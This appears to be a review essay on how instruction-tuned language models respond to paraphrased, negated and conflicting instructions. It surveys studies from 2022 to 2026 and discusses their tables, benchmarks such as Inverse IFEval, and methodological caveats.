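*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) compared wordings that models had seen during instruction tuning ("observed") with new ones. Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote 319 instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of short tests. The main comparison used 20 for MMLU and 10 for each of 14 BIG-bench tasks.

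The five models were all instruction-tuned and had 3 to 13 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues gave them no examples or further training and scored them by rank classification. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when a new wording replaced an observed one.

| Model | MMLU | BIG-bench, question answering | BIG-bench, yes/no | BIG-bench, several classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
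| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |

The average loss is 3.8 points. (The paper's text gives larger figures that don't match its table, including 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5.) Tests of Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters showed no sign that the loss shrinks with size.

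Each of the three drops above 10 points comes almost entirely from one dataset. Both Alpaca models dropped sharply on Vitamin C, a fact-checking dataset, where the smaller one fell from 51.4% to 18.1%. On the other dataset in that column, a language-identification dataset, both did slightly better with the new wordings. T0++ lost most of its 11 points on one dataset where it had scored an oddly high 99.6% with observed wordings. No other model scored above 77% on that dataset.

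The averages also don't show how much results varied among the new wordings. On a task about describing computer code, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 averaged 83.6% with observed wordings and 72.9% with new ones, and the standard deviation rose from 1.7 points to 22.2. Some new wordings must have worked about as well as the old ones while others failed badly.

The two sets of instructions differ in specificity as well as familiarity. The observed instructions were general enough to suit any task of a given type, whereas the students wrote the BIG-bench instructions for particular tasks. More specific instructions ought to help, so the drop is more surprising, unless the students' versions also presented the options less clearly.

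On MMLU, where both sets were general, the drop almost disappeared for the Flan-T5 models and T0++. Sun and colleagues think this is because the new MMLU wordings resembled the observed ones. To check, they recorded the largest Flan-T5's internal activity as it began to answer, and measured how far the activity for each new wording was from that for the nearest observed one. MMLU had the smallest average distance and the smallest drop, and BIG-bench question answering had the largest of each. Across individual wordings, however, the relationship between distance and drop was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

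### A familiar wrong instruction against a new right one

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 six kinds of instruction for seven BIG-bench datasets. The "closest" instruction came from the most similar task in the model's training. The "incorrect" one came from a completely different training task with the same form of answer.

| Instruction | Seen in training? | Describes the task? | Average accuracy |
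|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | yes | approximately | 60.5 |
| Incorrect | yes | no | 57.4 |
| Newly collected from students | no | yes | 56.8 |
| Written by the task's designer | no | yes | 56.4 |
| Nonsensical | no | no | 39.3 |
| Negated (the closest instruction, reversed) | almost | says not to do it | 30.0 |

A familiar instruction for the wrong task did about as well as new instructions for the right one, which is what surface matching predicts. The familiar instruction scored higher, but by 1 point or less, and scores varied by about 2 points within each kind of instruction. It beat both kinds of new instruction on only three of the seven datasets. Although it described the wrong task, it asked for the right form of answer.

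Surface matching explains the bottom of the table less well. The students' instructions and the nonsensical ones were equally new to the model, yet the students' instructions scored 17 points higher. Something in their content helped, even if it was only that they sounded like a request to classify.

The negated instruction has almost the same wording as the closest instruction, so a model that only matched phrases should have scored about 60% with it. Flan-T5 scored 30%. On a dataset about combining concepts, its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 11.2%, far below the 63.7% it reached with nonsense instructions. Such a low score suggests that the model was roughly following the negated instruction by picking answers it would normally reject. On two other datasets, negation made little difference (38.9% to 36.9%, and 62.8% to 65.5%), so the model evidently responded to a single reversing word only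 on some tasks.

### Making paraphrases produce the same answers

Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the sensitivity. They had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from the models' training data, then trained a short continuous prompt to sit in front of every instruction while the model's own weights stayed frozen. Training minimised

total loss = task loss + 0.8 × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities after a paraphrase differ from those after the original instruction. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so training adjusts the prompt to make paraphrases interchangeable.

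On BIG-bench, this raised Alpaca 7B's score with new wordings from 42.9% to 46.6% and hardly changed its score with observed wordings. The gap between the two scores shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3. For the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the gap shrank from 4.2 points to 2.2. Training the same kind of prompt without the KL term raised scores by at most 0.2 points, and retraining all of Flan-T5's weights on the paraphrases lowered its score with new wordings by more than 9 points.

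Since the weights did not change, the models could already do these tasks better than their results with the new wordings had indicated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliar instructions were useless to them. It fits a milder form of surface matching, in which unfamiliar wording makes a model less likely to use an ability it has.

### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* tested 20 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions whose options were labeled with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. The instruction changed to match the labels, for example by asking for only the letter. The models received no worked examples or weight updates, and an answer counted as correct only if it was exactly the right symbol.

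The table gives average accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. The last two columns cover 17 of the models.

| Option labels | Full prompt | Change when the instruction is removed | Options left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1 | −1.9 | 23.3 |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2 | −5.7 | 13.9 |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6 | −10.8 | 13.0 |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, numbers scored 35.5%, letters 22.3% and Roman numerals 20.2%. The effect varied enormously between models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters stayed within 1.2 points on MMLU whatever the labels, while a Llama model with 70 billion went from 80.6% with numbers to 8.4% with Roman numerals. (The largest models took only 5% of the questions, and all the models ran at reduced numerical precision.)

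Most of this gap seems to come from the form of the answer. On MMLU-Pro, 98.8% of answers used a permitted symbol when the labels were numbers, compared with 51.2% for letters and 44.1% for Roman numerals. Many models wrote a numeral after an instruction to write a letter. That is a failure to follow an instruction, but it doesn't mean the model knew less about the question or misread it. Rank classification might have shown a much smaller gap.

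Removing the instruction is a better test of whether models use it. The four of the 17 models that scored above 60% on MMLU with Roman numerals lost the most without the instruction, between 26 and 42 points. They must have been using it to choose the form of their answers. Models that scored near zero could not drop much further, so their small changes show little about whether they used the instruction.

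The test with blank options is more ambiguous. The model saw the question and the option labels, with no text beside them. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* treats scores below chance as evidence that models can't carry out even a simple instruction. But a model would also score zero if it answered the question in words or pointed out that the options were missing, and a user might prefer either reply to a random letter.

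### Twelve ways to ask for eight words

Newer and larger models are still sensitive to phrasing. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 instruction-tuned models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 100 short requests that had to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program scored each response by counting all its words. The models got no examples or further training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of the eight models they made.

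Models complied with the standard wording, "Answer using exactly N words", about half the time. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, for each of the other 11 wordings. The figures cover 11 models, or 9 where marked with an asterisk. Two Gemini models are left out because nearly all their saved outputs failed.

| Wording | Change |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | +0.7 |
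| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | −6.7* |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | −18.2* |
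| Avoid using any number of words other than N | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | −30.5 |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences between wordings to a combination of properties, including length, the position of the number and sentence structure. Negation doesn't explain the pattern, since the double negative "Do not fail to…" did as well as the standard wording, while a plain positive sentence with the number at the end lost 18 points.

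The three wordings that lost least all contain the phrase "exactly N words", and none of the other eight does. If that phrase is common in training data, a model could respond to it through surface matching, without working out the rest of the sentence. But the third and fourth wordings lost similar amounts, so the phrase doesn't sharply separate the results, and it may just be the clearest way to make the request. Testing this explanation would require varying the phrase and the sentence around it separately.

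A related experiment asked models to use a given word exactly once. Across six models, compliance fell from 77.4% when the instruction was worded positively to 44.3% when it was worded as something to avoid. The usual error was to leave the word out. In the analysis of seven models, the share of outputs without the word rose from 22.8% to 58.9%. The models seem to respond to "avoid" and the word itself but miss the exception that reverses the sentence's meaning.

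Avoidance wording didn't always lower compliance. When the models had to output only JSON, a strict text format, they complied 20.6% of the time with avoidance wording and 13.1% with positive wording. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, avoidance wording lowered compliance only from 89.4% to 80.6%. Wording may matter most when a model is near the limit of what it can do, because a slight disturbance is then enough to make it fail.

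Five human annotators also judged several of these wordings. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" means exactly N words, yet the models scored 12 points lower with it. The annotators only interpreted the instructions, and nobody measured whether people writing eight-word answers would also miss the length more often after an awkwardly worded request.

These effects can change how models rank. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.8 for first place, and 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order under both wordings reversed order.

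### How two paraphrases drift apart inside a model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. At each layer, a model represents the prompt so far as a vector, and it computes the probabilities for the next word from the last of these vectors. The argument has four steps:

1. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and call their vectors at some layer h₀ and h₁.
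2. Measure the gradient at h₀, which describes how the log probability of the correct answer changes as each number in the vector changes slightly.
3. If h₁ is close to h₀, the change in log probability is roughly the gradient multiplied by the difference h₁ − h₀, number by number, and added up. This is a first-order Taylor expansion.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between the vectors.

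In symbols, to a first approximation:

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose the gradient has length 0.01 and the vectors are 70 units apart. The limit is then 0.7, so an answer with a probability of 0.40 under one prompt could have a probability anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.80 under the other. If the vectors were 1 unit apart, the range would be only 0.396 to 0.404.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in models with up to 4 billion parameters, apparently without instruction tuning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between same-meaning prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to phrasing because they don't bring paraphrases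 closer together.

The distances for the image classifier and the language model aren't directly comparable. The classifier's vectors were rescaled to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and a distance of 70 must come from vectors that were not rescaled. If a language model's vectors get longer from layer to layer, the distances will grow even when the directions stay as similar as before. A high limit also allows a large change but does not cause one. Two results do support the paper's explanation. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit scored worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, and forcing the two vectors to match at one layer reduced the sensitivity.

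Their comparison of different edits bears more directly on surface matching. In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved the vectors further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them less than either. Reordering a template's words moved them further than replacing a word with a synonym. The edits that most disturbed the token sequence had the largest effect, although a reader would hardly notice some of them.

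They also found that the choice among 12 templates usually explained more of the variation in the correct answer's score than the choice of question did. A template that raised the scores of all the options equally would produce the same result without changing any answers, so this doesn't show that the template matters more than the question.

### Does training on one wording make the others work worse?

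If models match the surface form of instructions, fine-tuning them on a task with one fixed instruction should make them depend on that instruction's wording. Choi (2026) tested this in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* by fine-tuning instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answered a search query. Choi trained them on 10,000 labelled pairs using LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen.

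Each model was then tested on ten paraphrases that were not in its training data. The score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the top ten results are ordered. Choi defines instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of this score across the paraphrases.

| Model | Before training | After, with a short instruction | After, with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
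| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before training, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. Training on one wording made its score vary much less across all the others, the opposite of what surface matching would predict. Only the 8-billion-parameter model showed weak signs of being tied to its training instruction. Neither of its changes was reliably different from zero, but the difference between the two trained versions was. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same tendency, though not significantly, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did not show it.

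The smaller models' scores may have been steadier because, as in other fine-tuning experiments, the labelled pairs made the instruction redundant. All ten paraphrases meant the same thing, so steady scores don't show whether a model understood every version or ignored them all.

Choi also warns that the scoring method can create or remove an effect. On a second task, judging whether products match a search, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive after training when scored on its written answers (from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction). When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Average accuracy was nearly the same either way, and 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the discrepancy. The differences were half a percentage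 point at most, but that was enough to reverse the conclusion.

### Surface matching explains only some of the results

Surface matching is most convincing as an explanation where familiar wording matters more than clear meaning. For example, the incorrect instructions did as well as the students' correct ones, and the awkward sentences worked because they contained "exactly N words". Surface matching may also help explain why T0 3B did as well on RTE with some misleading templates as with good ones.

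Labelled examples and task cues can make an instruction redundant, which can explain most of the insensitivity to meaning without surface matching. Surface matching also can't explain why Flan-T5's accuracy halved when a familiar instruction was negated, or why the models that handled Roman numerals best got worse by the most when the instruction to use them was removed.

These models are better described as using the meaning of an instruction, but less reliably when the wording is unfamiliar. An experiment could separate the effects of meaning and wording by testing a correct and a reversed version of each instruction, each in both familiar and unfamiliar words. Sun and colleagues came closest to this with six conditions, but they tested only one model, from 2022, and included no reversed instruction in unfamiliar words.

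## When an instruction contradicts the usual task, which do models follow?

An instruction to give a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question conflicts with the usual task. Unlike an irrelevant instruction, it can show whether a model uses its instruction or relies on task cues, because everything else points to the right answer.

In 2022, models of every size mostly gave the usual answer even when told not to. In a July 2026 test, the smallest models still did, but a model with 27 billion parameters nearly always avoided it. Size explains only part of the difference. How developers train a model and whether it reasons before answering also matter a great deal.

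### Asking for wrong answers in 2022

*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) tested models on nine benchmarks, three each on common sense, sentence completion and factual questions. The models were given 300 items from each benchmark, once with a normal instruction and once with a negated version of it. "Generate the correct answer to the following question" became "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question", and a request for a natural ending to a story became a request for an unnatural one. The models chose between possible answers, and under the negated instruction any wrong answer counted as correct.

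The main models were OPT and GPT-3, which had 125 million to 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They were tested without examples or further training. On all nine benchmarks, larger models tended to score higher with the original instruction and lower with the negated one. Jang and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law. The average of the two scores stayed at about 50% at every model size.

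That steady average explains the decline. Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a large one answers 90, and both ignore the word "incorrect". Under the negated instruction they will give the same answers as before and score 40 and 10, so each model's average across the two instructions will be 50. The larger models therefore aren't necessarily worse at reading instructions. As far as these scores show, none of the models used the negation, and the larger ones scored lower because they were better at finding the answer they were supposed to avoid.

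Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Instruction tuning helped slightly. T0 (3 and 11 billion parameters) and four sizes of InstructGPT still did worse on negated instructions as they grew.
- Solved examples in the prompt helped only in some cases. The one clear success among the results they highlight was the largest GPT-3 on factual questions.
- Fine-tuning OPT models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on negated instructions raised their scores on those instructions but lowered their scores on the original ones, so the average stayed at about 50%.

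We would expect the last result from a model that doesn't use the instruction. Training on negated prompts teaches it to pick wrong answers, and it then picks them whether or not the prompt is negated. Training on a mixture of original and negated instructions would have better tested whether a model can learn to distinguish them.

Three 13-year-olds answered 100 items from each of three benchmarks, and half of the items had negated instructions. The best method for the models was still 31.3% behind the children on average. Three children are a small sample, but the result agrees with the later finding that adults mostly follow a misleading question.

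The test was hard for models without instruction tuning. In one benchmark, the possible endings come directly after the word "because", so a sensible ending is the most natural continuation even when an earlier sentence asks for an inappropriate one. The instructions also differ very little, often only by the prefix "in-" or "un-", and each benchmark used only one pair of wordings. Jang and colleagues suspect that negated requests are so rare in pretraining text that large models treat the negation as an error, but they did not test this.

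### Redefining the answer words

In Webson and Pavlick's experiment with "cat" and "dog" as answers, nothing in the template told the model what those words meant. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, supplied the missing explanation. Their instructions say which word to output in each case, and the words range from the obvious to the perverse. For film reviews, the mappings were as follows:

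| Type of mapping | Output for a positive review | Output for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | "positive", "1" or "yes" | "negative", "0" or "no" |
| Neutral | "foo", "sfo", "lake", or the reverse | "bar", "lax", "river", or the reverse |
| Unnatural | "negative", "0" or "no" | "positive", "1" or "yes" |

Each instruction used one pair of words, such as "lake" for positive reviews and "river" for negative ones. Li and colleagues tested 12 such pairs on 100 items from each of nine two-way classification datasets, which covered sentiment, inference, paraphrase and subjectivity. All the models were instruction-tuned. In the main tests, Li and colleagues gave them no examples and scored the answers they wrote.

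Smaller models did worse with neutral words than with natural ones, but the gap almost closed for the strongest OpenAI models of the time (text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4). These models could use arbitrary words as answers if the instruction explained what the words meant. This supports the suspicion that the models Webson and Pavlick tested had trouble with "cat" and "dog" partly because the instructions didn't explain them, although those models were much smaller.

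With unnatural words, the result depended on the model family:

| Family | Sizes tested | Accuracy with unnatural words as size grew |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 80 million to 11 billion | fell, then rose, but well below 50% |
| OPT-IML | 1.3 and 30 billion | fell, and well below 50% |
| Vicuna | 7 and 13 billion | rose |
| OpenAI's models | mostly undisclosed, up to GPT-4 | rose |

Even the best models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, lost 11.8 and 15.7 points of accuracy, respectively, with unnatural words compared with natural ones. Among the unnatural mappings, swapped numbers were the easiest for the largest model in each family, followed by swapped "yes" and "no". The hardest mapping swapped the dataset's own label names, such as "positive" and "negative", and ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged about 50% on it.

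The results for individual datasets don't fit Li and colleagues' description of this as similar to random guessing. On film reviews, ChatGPT did slightly better with swapped labels than with the usual ones, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 5%. On SICK, an inference dataset, their accuracy fell by 96% and 99%, to almost zero, whereas guessing would have scored 50%. To score close to zero on a two-way task, a model has to judge nearly every pair correctly and then write the usual label instead of the swapped one.

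GPT-4 obeyed the swap almost perfectly on sentiment but ignored it almost completely on inference, although the two instructions had the same form. Li and colleagues suggest that inference takes more reasoning than sentiment, which makes the extra step of swapping harder. Webson and Pavlick's main experiments used inference, so they may have picked a task on which models are unusually likely to ignore instructions.

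The results of asking the models to think step by step support this explanation. The prompt raised the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 considerably on inference but helped little on sentiment. Even with it, GPT-4 scored 24.3 points lower than with the usual labels, and the largest Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models stayed below 50%.

Four solved examples had very different effects on the two strongest models' average accuracy over the nine datasets. Li and colleagues used later versions of both models for this comparison.

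| Model | Usual labels, no examples | Usual labels, four examples | Swapped labels, no examples | Swapped labels, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.8 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 58.4 | 88.4 |

GPT-4 could write the swapped labels, but with the instruction alone it often didn't. Four examples of what the instruction meant were enough to change that. Li and colleagues say that people could easily follow these instructions, but they did not test this with people.

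*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reuses the method, with the same nine datasets and 12 mappings, on models that handle both images and text.

### The same questions with two instructions

The clearest recent test of size is *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, which Farajidizaji and Raina published in July 2026. They used five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models from one family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models got no examples, and their weights did not change. Each item came with a usual instruction and a conflicting one:

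| Task | Usual instruction | Conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the correct option | Pick an incorrect option |
| Sentiment | Give the text's sentiment | Give the opposite sentiment |
| Arithmetic problems | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

Farajidizaji and Raina used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction. They used rank classification for multiple choice and sentiment, and took the last number in the model's written response for arithmetic. They turned off the models' reasoning mode.

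They always score answers against the usual one, even when the instruction asks for something else. Their main measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, covers only the items that a model gets right under the usual instruction:

failure rate = items with the usual answer under both instructions ÷ items with the usual answer under the usual instruction

For example, an invented problem might involve four boxes of six eggs, where the usual instruction asks for 24 and the conflicting instruction asks for 48. The calculation includes this problem if the model answers 24 under the usual instruction.

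| Answer to "give twice the answer" | Matches the usual answer? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | yes | a failure |
| 48 | no | not a failure |
| 40 | no | not a failure |

If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right under the usual instruction and still gives the usual answer to 20 of those 80 under the conflicting instruction, its failure rate is 25%.

Leaving out the items a model can't do changes its measured failure rate considerably. On one set of social-media texts, the largest model gave the true sentiment 10.0% of the time when asked for the opposite, but its failure rate was only 2.7% with those items left out. Most of the other cases were texts that it normally misjudges, so reversing its own mistaken judgement produced the true label.

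The table shows averages over each task's three datasets, in per cent.

| Model | Multiple choice, usual accuracy | Failure rate | Sentiment, usual accuracy | Failure rate | Arithmetic, usual accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 64.2 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 95.7 | 23.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 78.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89.5 | 49.2 | 91.3 | 32.9 | 69.4 | 25.0 |
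| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.1 | 20.3 | 91.2 | 42.4 | 79.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.5 | 2.0 | 93.9 | 4.6 | 95.9 | 8.3 |

The result is clearest for sentiment. Under the usual instruction, the smallest model was nearly as accurate as the largest. But when asked for the opposite sentiment, the smallest model repeated its earlier correct answer about 96% of the time, while the largest did so less than 5% of the time.

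The middle of the table is harder to interpret. A model that was confused by the conflicting instruction and guessed at random would have a failure rate of 25% on four-option questions and 50% on sentiment. The 9-billion-parameter model's rate was 25.1% on a set of reading-comprehension questions, so it may have followed the instruction on three-quarters of them, or it may have been guessing. Only the 27-billion-parameter model's rate was far below the guessing rate on all six of these datasets.

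The arithmetic failure rates are lower partly because any wrong number counts as compliance, like the 40 in the example above. The 2-billion-parameter model's failure rate of 23.3% therefore doesn't show that it doubled the other answers. On the MultiArith dataset, its rate is based on the roughly 11 problems it could solve. Moving from the 9-billion-parameter model to the largest also helped least on MultiArith, where the failure rate rose from 5.2% to 17.7%. Farajidizaji and Raina don't explain this.

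Whether medium-sized models followed the conflicting instruction depended heavily on its wording. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57.3% over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. With only three values, a standard deviation that large means the highest and lowest rates were more than 80 points apart. The model must have mostly followed one wording and mostly ignored another, although all three asked for the opposite sentiment.

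### Why did the effect of size reverse?

The 2022 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to. In Jang and colleagues' test, scores on negated instructions fell as models grew because the models got better at the usual task and ignored the negation at every size. The smallest Qwen models behaved similarly, with both accuracy and failure rates rising from 0.8 to 2 billion parameters on all three multiple-choice datasets. But larger models began to use the conflicting instruction, so getting better at the usual task no longer lowered their scores.

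Size can't be the main reason, because the 27-billion-parameter Qwen is less than a sixth the size of the largest GPT-3. Training is a more likely reason. GPT-3 and OPT had no instruction tuning, and developers have since put much more work into training models on requests. Many also include instruction data in pretraining. The five Qwen models share a training recipe, so their results show the effect of size under that recipe, and the effect might differ under another.

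Training may also explain the differences among the four model families that Li and colleagues tested. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML learned mostly from standard language-processing datasets, in which a positive review is always labelled "positive", and both did worse than chance when the words were unnatural. Vicuna learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models learned partly from requests written by customers. Both of these families improved with size. Tuning on thousands of conventional labels may strengthen the habit of using them, which a conflicting instruction has to overcome. The families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this. But Sun and colleagues' negated instructions changed Flan-T5's results on some datasets and hardly at all on others, which suggests a similarly strong habit.

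Some of the reversal may come from differences in test design. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models got worse with size in Jang and colleagues' test and better in Li and colleagues', although the largest models tested were different. Li and colleagues spelled out what to write in each case and had the model write it. Jang and colleagues changed one word and compared full answers, which favours the answer that reads more naturally. The Qwen test compared single letters or labels, and one version of its prompt included an explicit instruction not to select the correct option.

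### Unusual requests to larger models

Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues at ByteDance and several Chinese universities tested larger models on a wider range of requests in *Inverse IFEval* (2025). They examined instruction-tuning data, listed the habits it encourages, and wrote requests that go against those habits. The benchmark has 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese.

| Type | Items | Example |
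|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | A multiple-choice question with no correct option |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Answer in three sentences with one, two and three typing errors |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write a database command and add no comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraphs |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions, but only five correctly |
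| Instructional induction | 154 | Two people run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Answer only the last of several questions, after the user withdraws the others |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a passage that credits a Sherlock Holmes novel to H. G. Wells |

Other language models judged the responses. After some adjustment, they agreed with human experts 98% of the time on a validation set. The next table gives English scores for 12 of the 22 models and shows two of the eight types separately. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer.

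| Model | Overall | Deliberately incorrect answers | Question correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 93.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 86.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 32.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 30.8 | 51.9 |
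| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 49.2 | 57.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40.3 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 30.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Qwen3 series that larger models do better. That is true of the pairs in the table, but reasoning made more difference than size. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning scored 9 points higher than a version without reasoning that was nearly eight times as large. OpenAI's o3-mini came within a point of o3.

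Reasoning helped most with the requests for deliberately incorrect answers, which are the closest to Jang and colleagues' test. In Chinese, the larger Qwen3 scored 20.4% without reasoning and 94.6% with it. This fits the effect of step-by-step prompting on GPT-4. A model that reasons can find the usual answer before deciding what to do with it, whereas a model that answers at once has to do both in one step.

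Reasoning isn't enough, however, since GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers and scored only 32.6% on these items in English and 13.6% in Chinese. Some models may notice the request but resist it because their developers trained them not to state falsehoods. The wording may also mislead models. One item said "you can only answer 1 correctly", which a model could read as a prediction of its score, and ByteDance's Doubao answered all five questions correctly.

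One type of item in *Inverse IFEval*, question correction, tests whether a model points out a mistake without being told to look for one, rather than whether it obeys an instruction. (*The Atomic Instruction Gap* scored the opposite way, marking a model wrong if it pointed out that the options were blank.) Both Qwen3 models did much worse on question correction with reasoning than without. Claude 4 Opus's response to one item shows how this can happen. It worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams and noted that 75 was not among the options, but still chose 45, treating the item as an ordinary multiple-choice question.

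Some of the judging is also debatable. GPT-OSS failed one item for writing a numbered list when it had been told to avoid "bullet point format". Many people would agree with the verdict, but the model had not used any bullet points.

The models can follow more of these instructions than one attempt suggests. When Zhang and colleagues took 32 responses to each item and kept the best, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90 or higher. These models therefore produced an acceptable response to most items at least occasionally, so many of the failures in the table reflect unreliable compliance rather than a complete inability to comply.

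### Scores from 2026

Scores on the benchmark have risen a little since September 2025, when the best English score was 75.7. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), which describes ByteDance's own models, reports 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 77.1 for Seed2.0 Lite, 74.8 for GPT-5 mini and 69.3 for Seed2.0 Mini. In a longer comparison by ByteDance Seed, all nine models scored between 69.3 and 80.9, and Seed2.0 Pro, the largest of ByteDance's new models, scored 78.9.

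ByteDance wrote the benchmark, trained three of the nine models and ran the comparison, so an independent run would be useful. Size seems to have some effect, since the three Seed2.0 models rank in order of size. But Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, scored highest. The tested models are at least a generation behind the strongest models of October 2026.

These scores also don't show how often a model does the usual task when it should follow the instruction. *Inverse IFEval* has no matching set of items with ordinary instructions, so a model that can't count its own typing errors loses marks just like one that refuses to make any. The Qwen test has that control, but it covers only models of up to 27 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off. Repeating it on the largest reasoning models would take little work, because it needs only existing datasets and a second instruction.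 Good results on the usual task could not safely replace this test. Farajidizaji and Raina cite 2026 work by Fu and colleagues in which reasoning models that were better at mathematics did not necessarily keep to a user's constraints while solving the problems.
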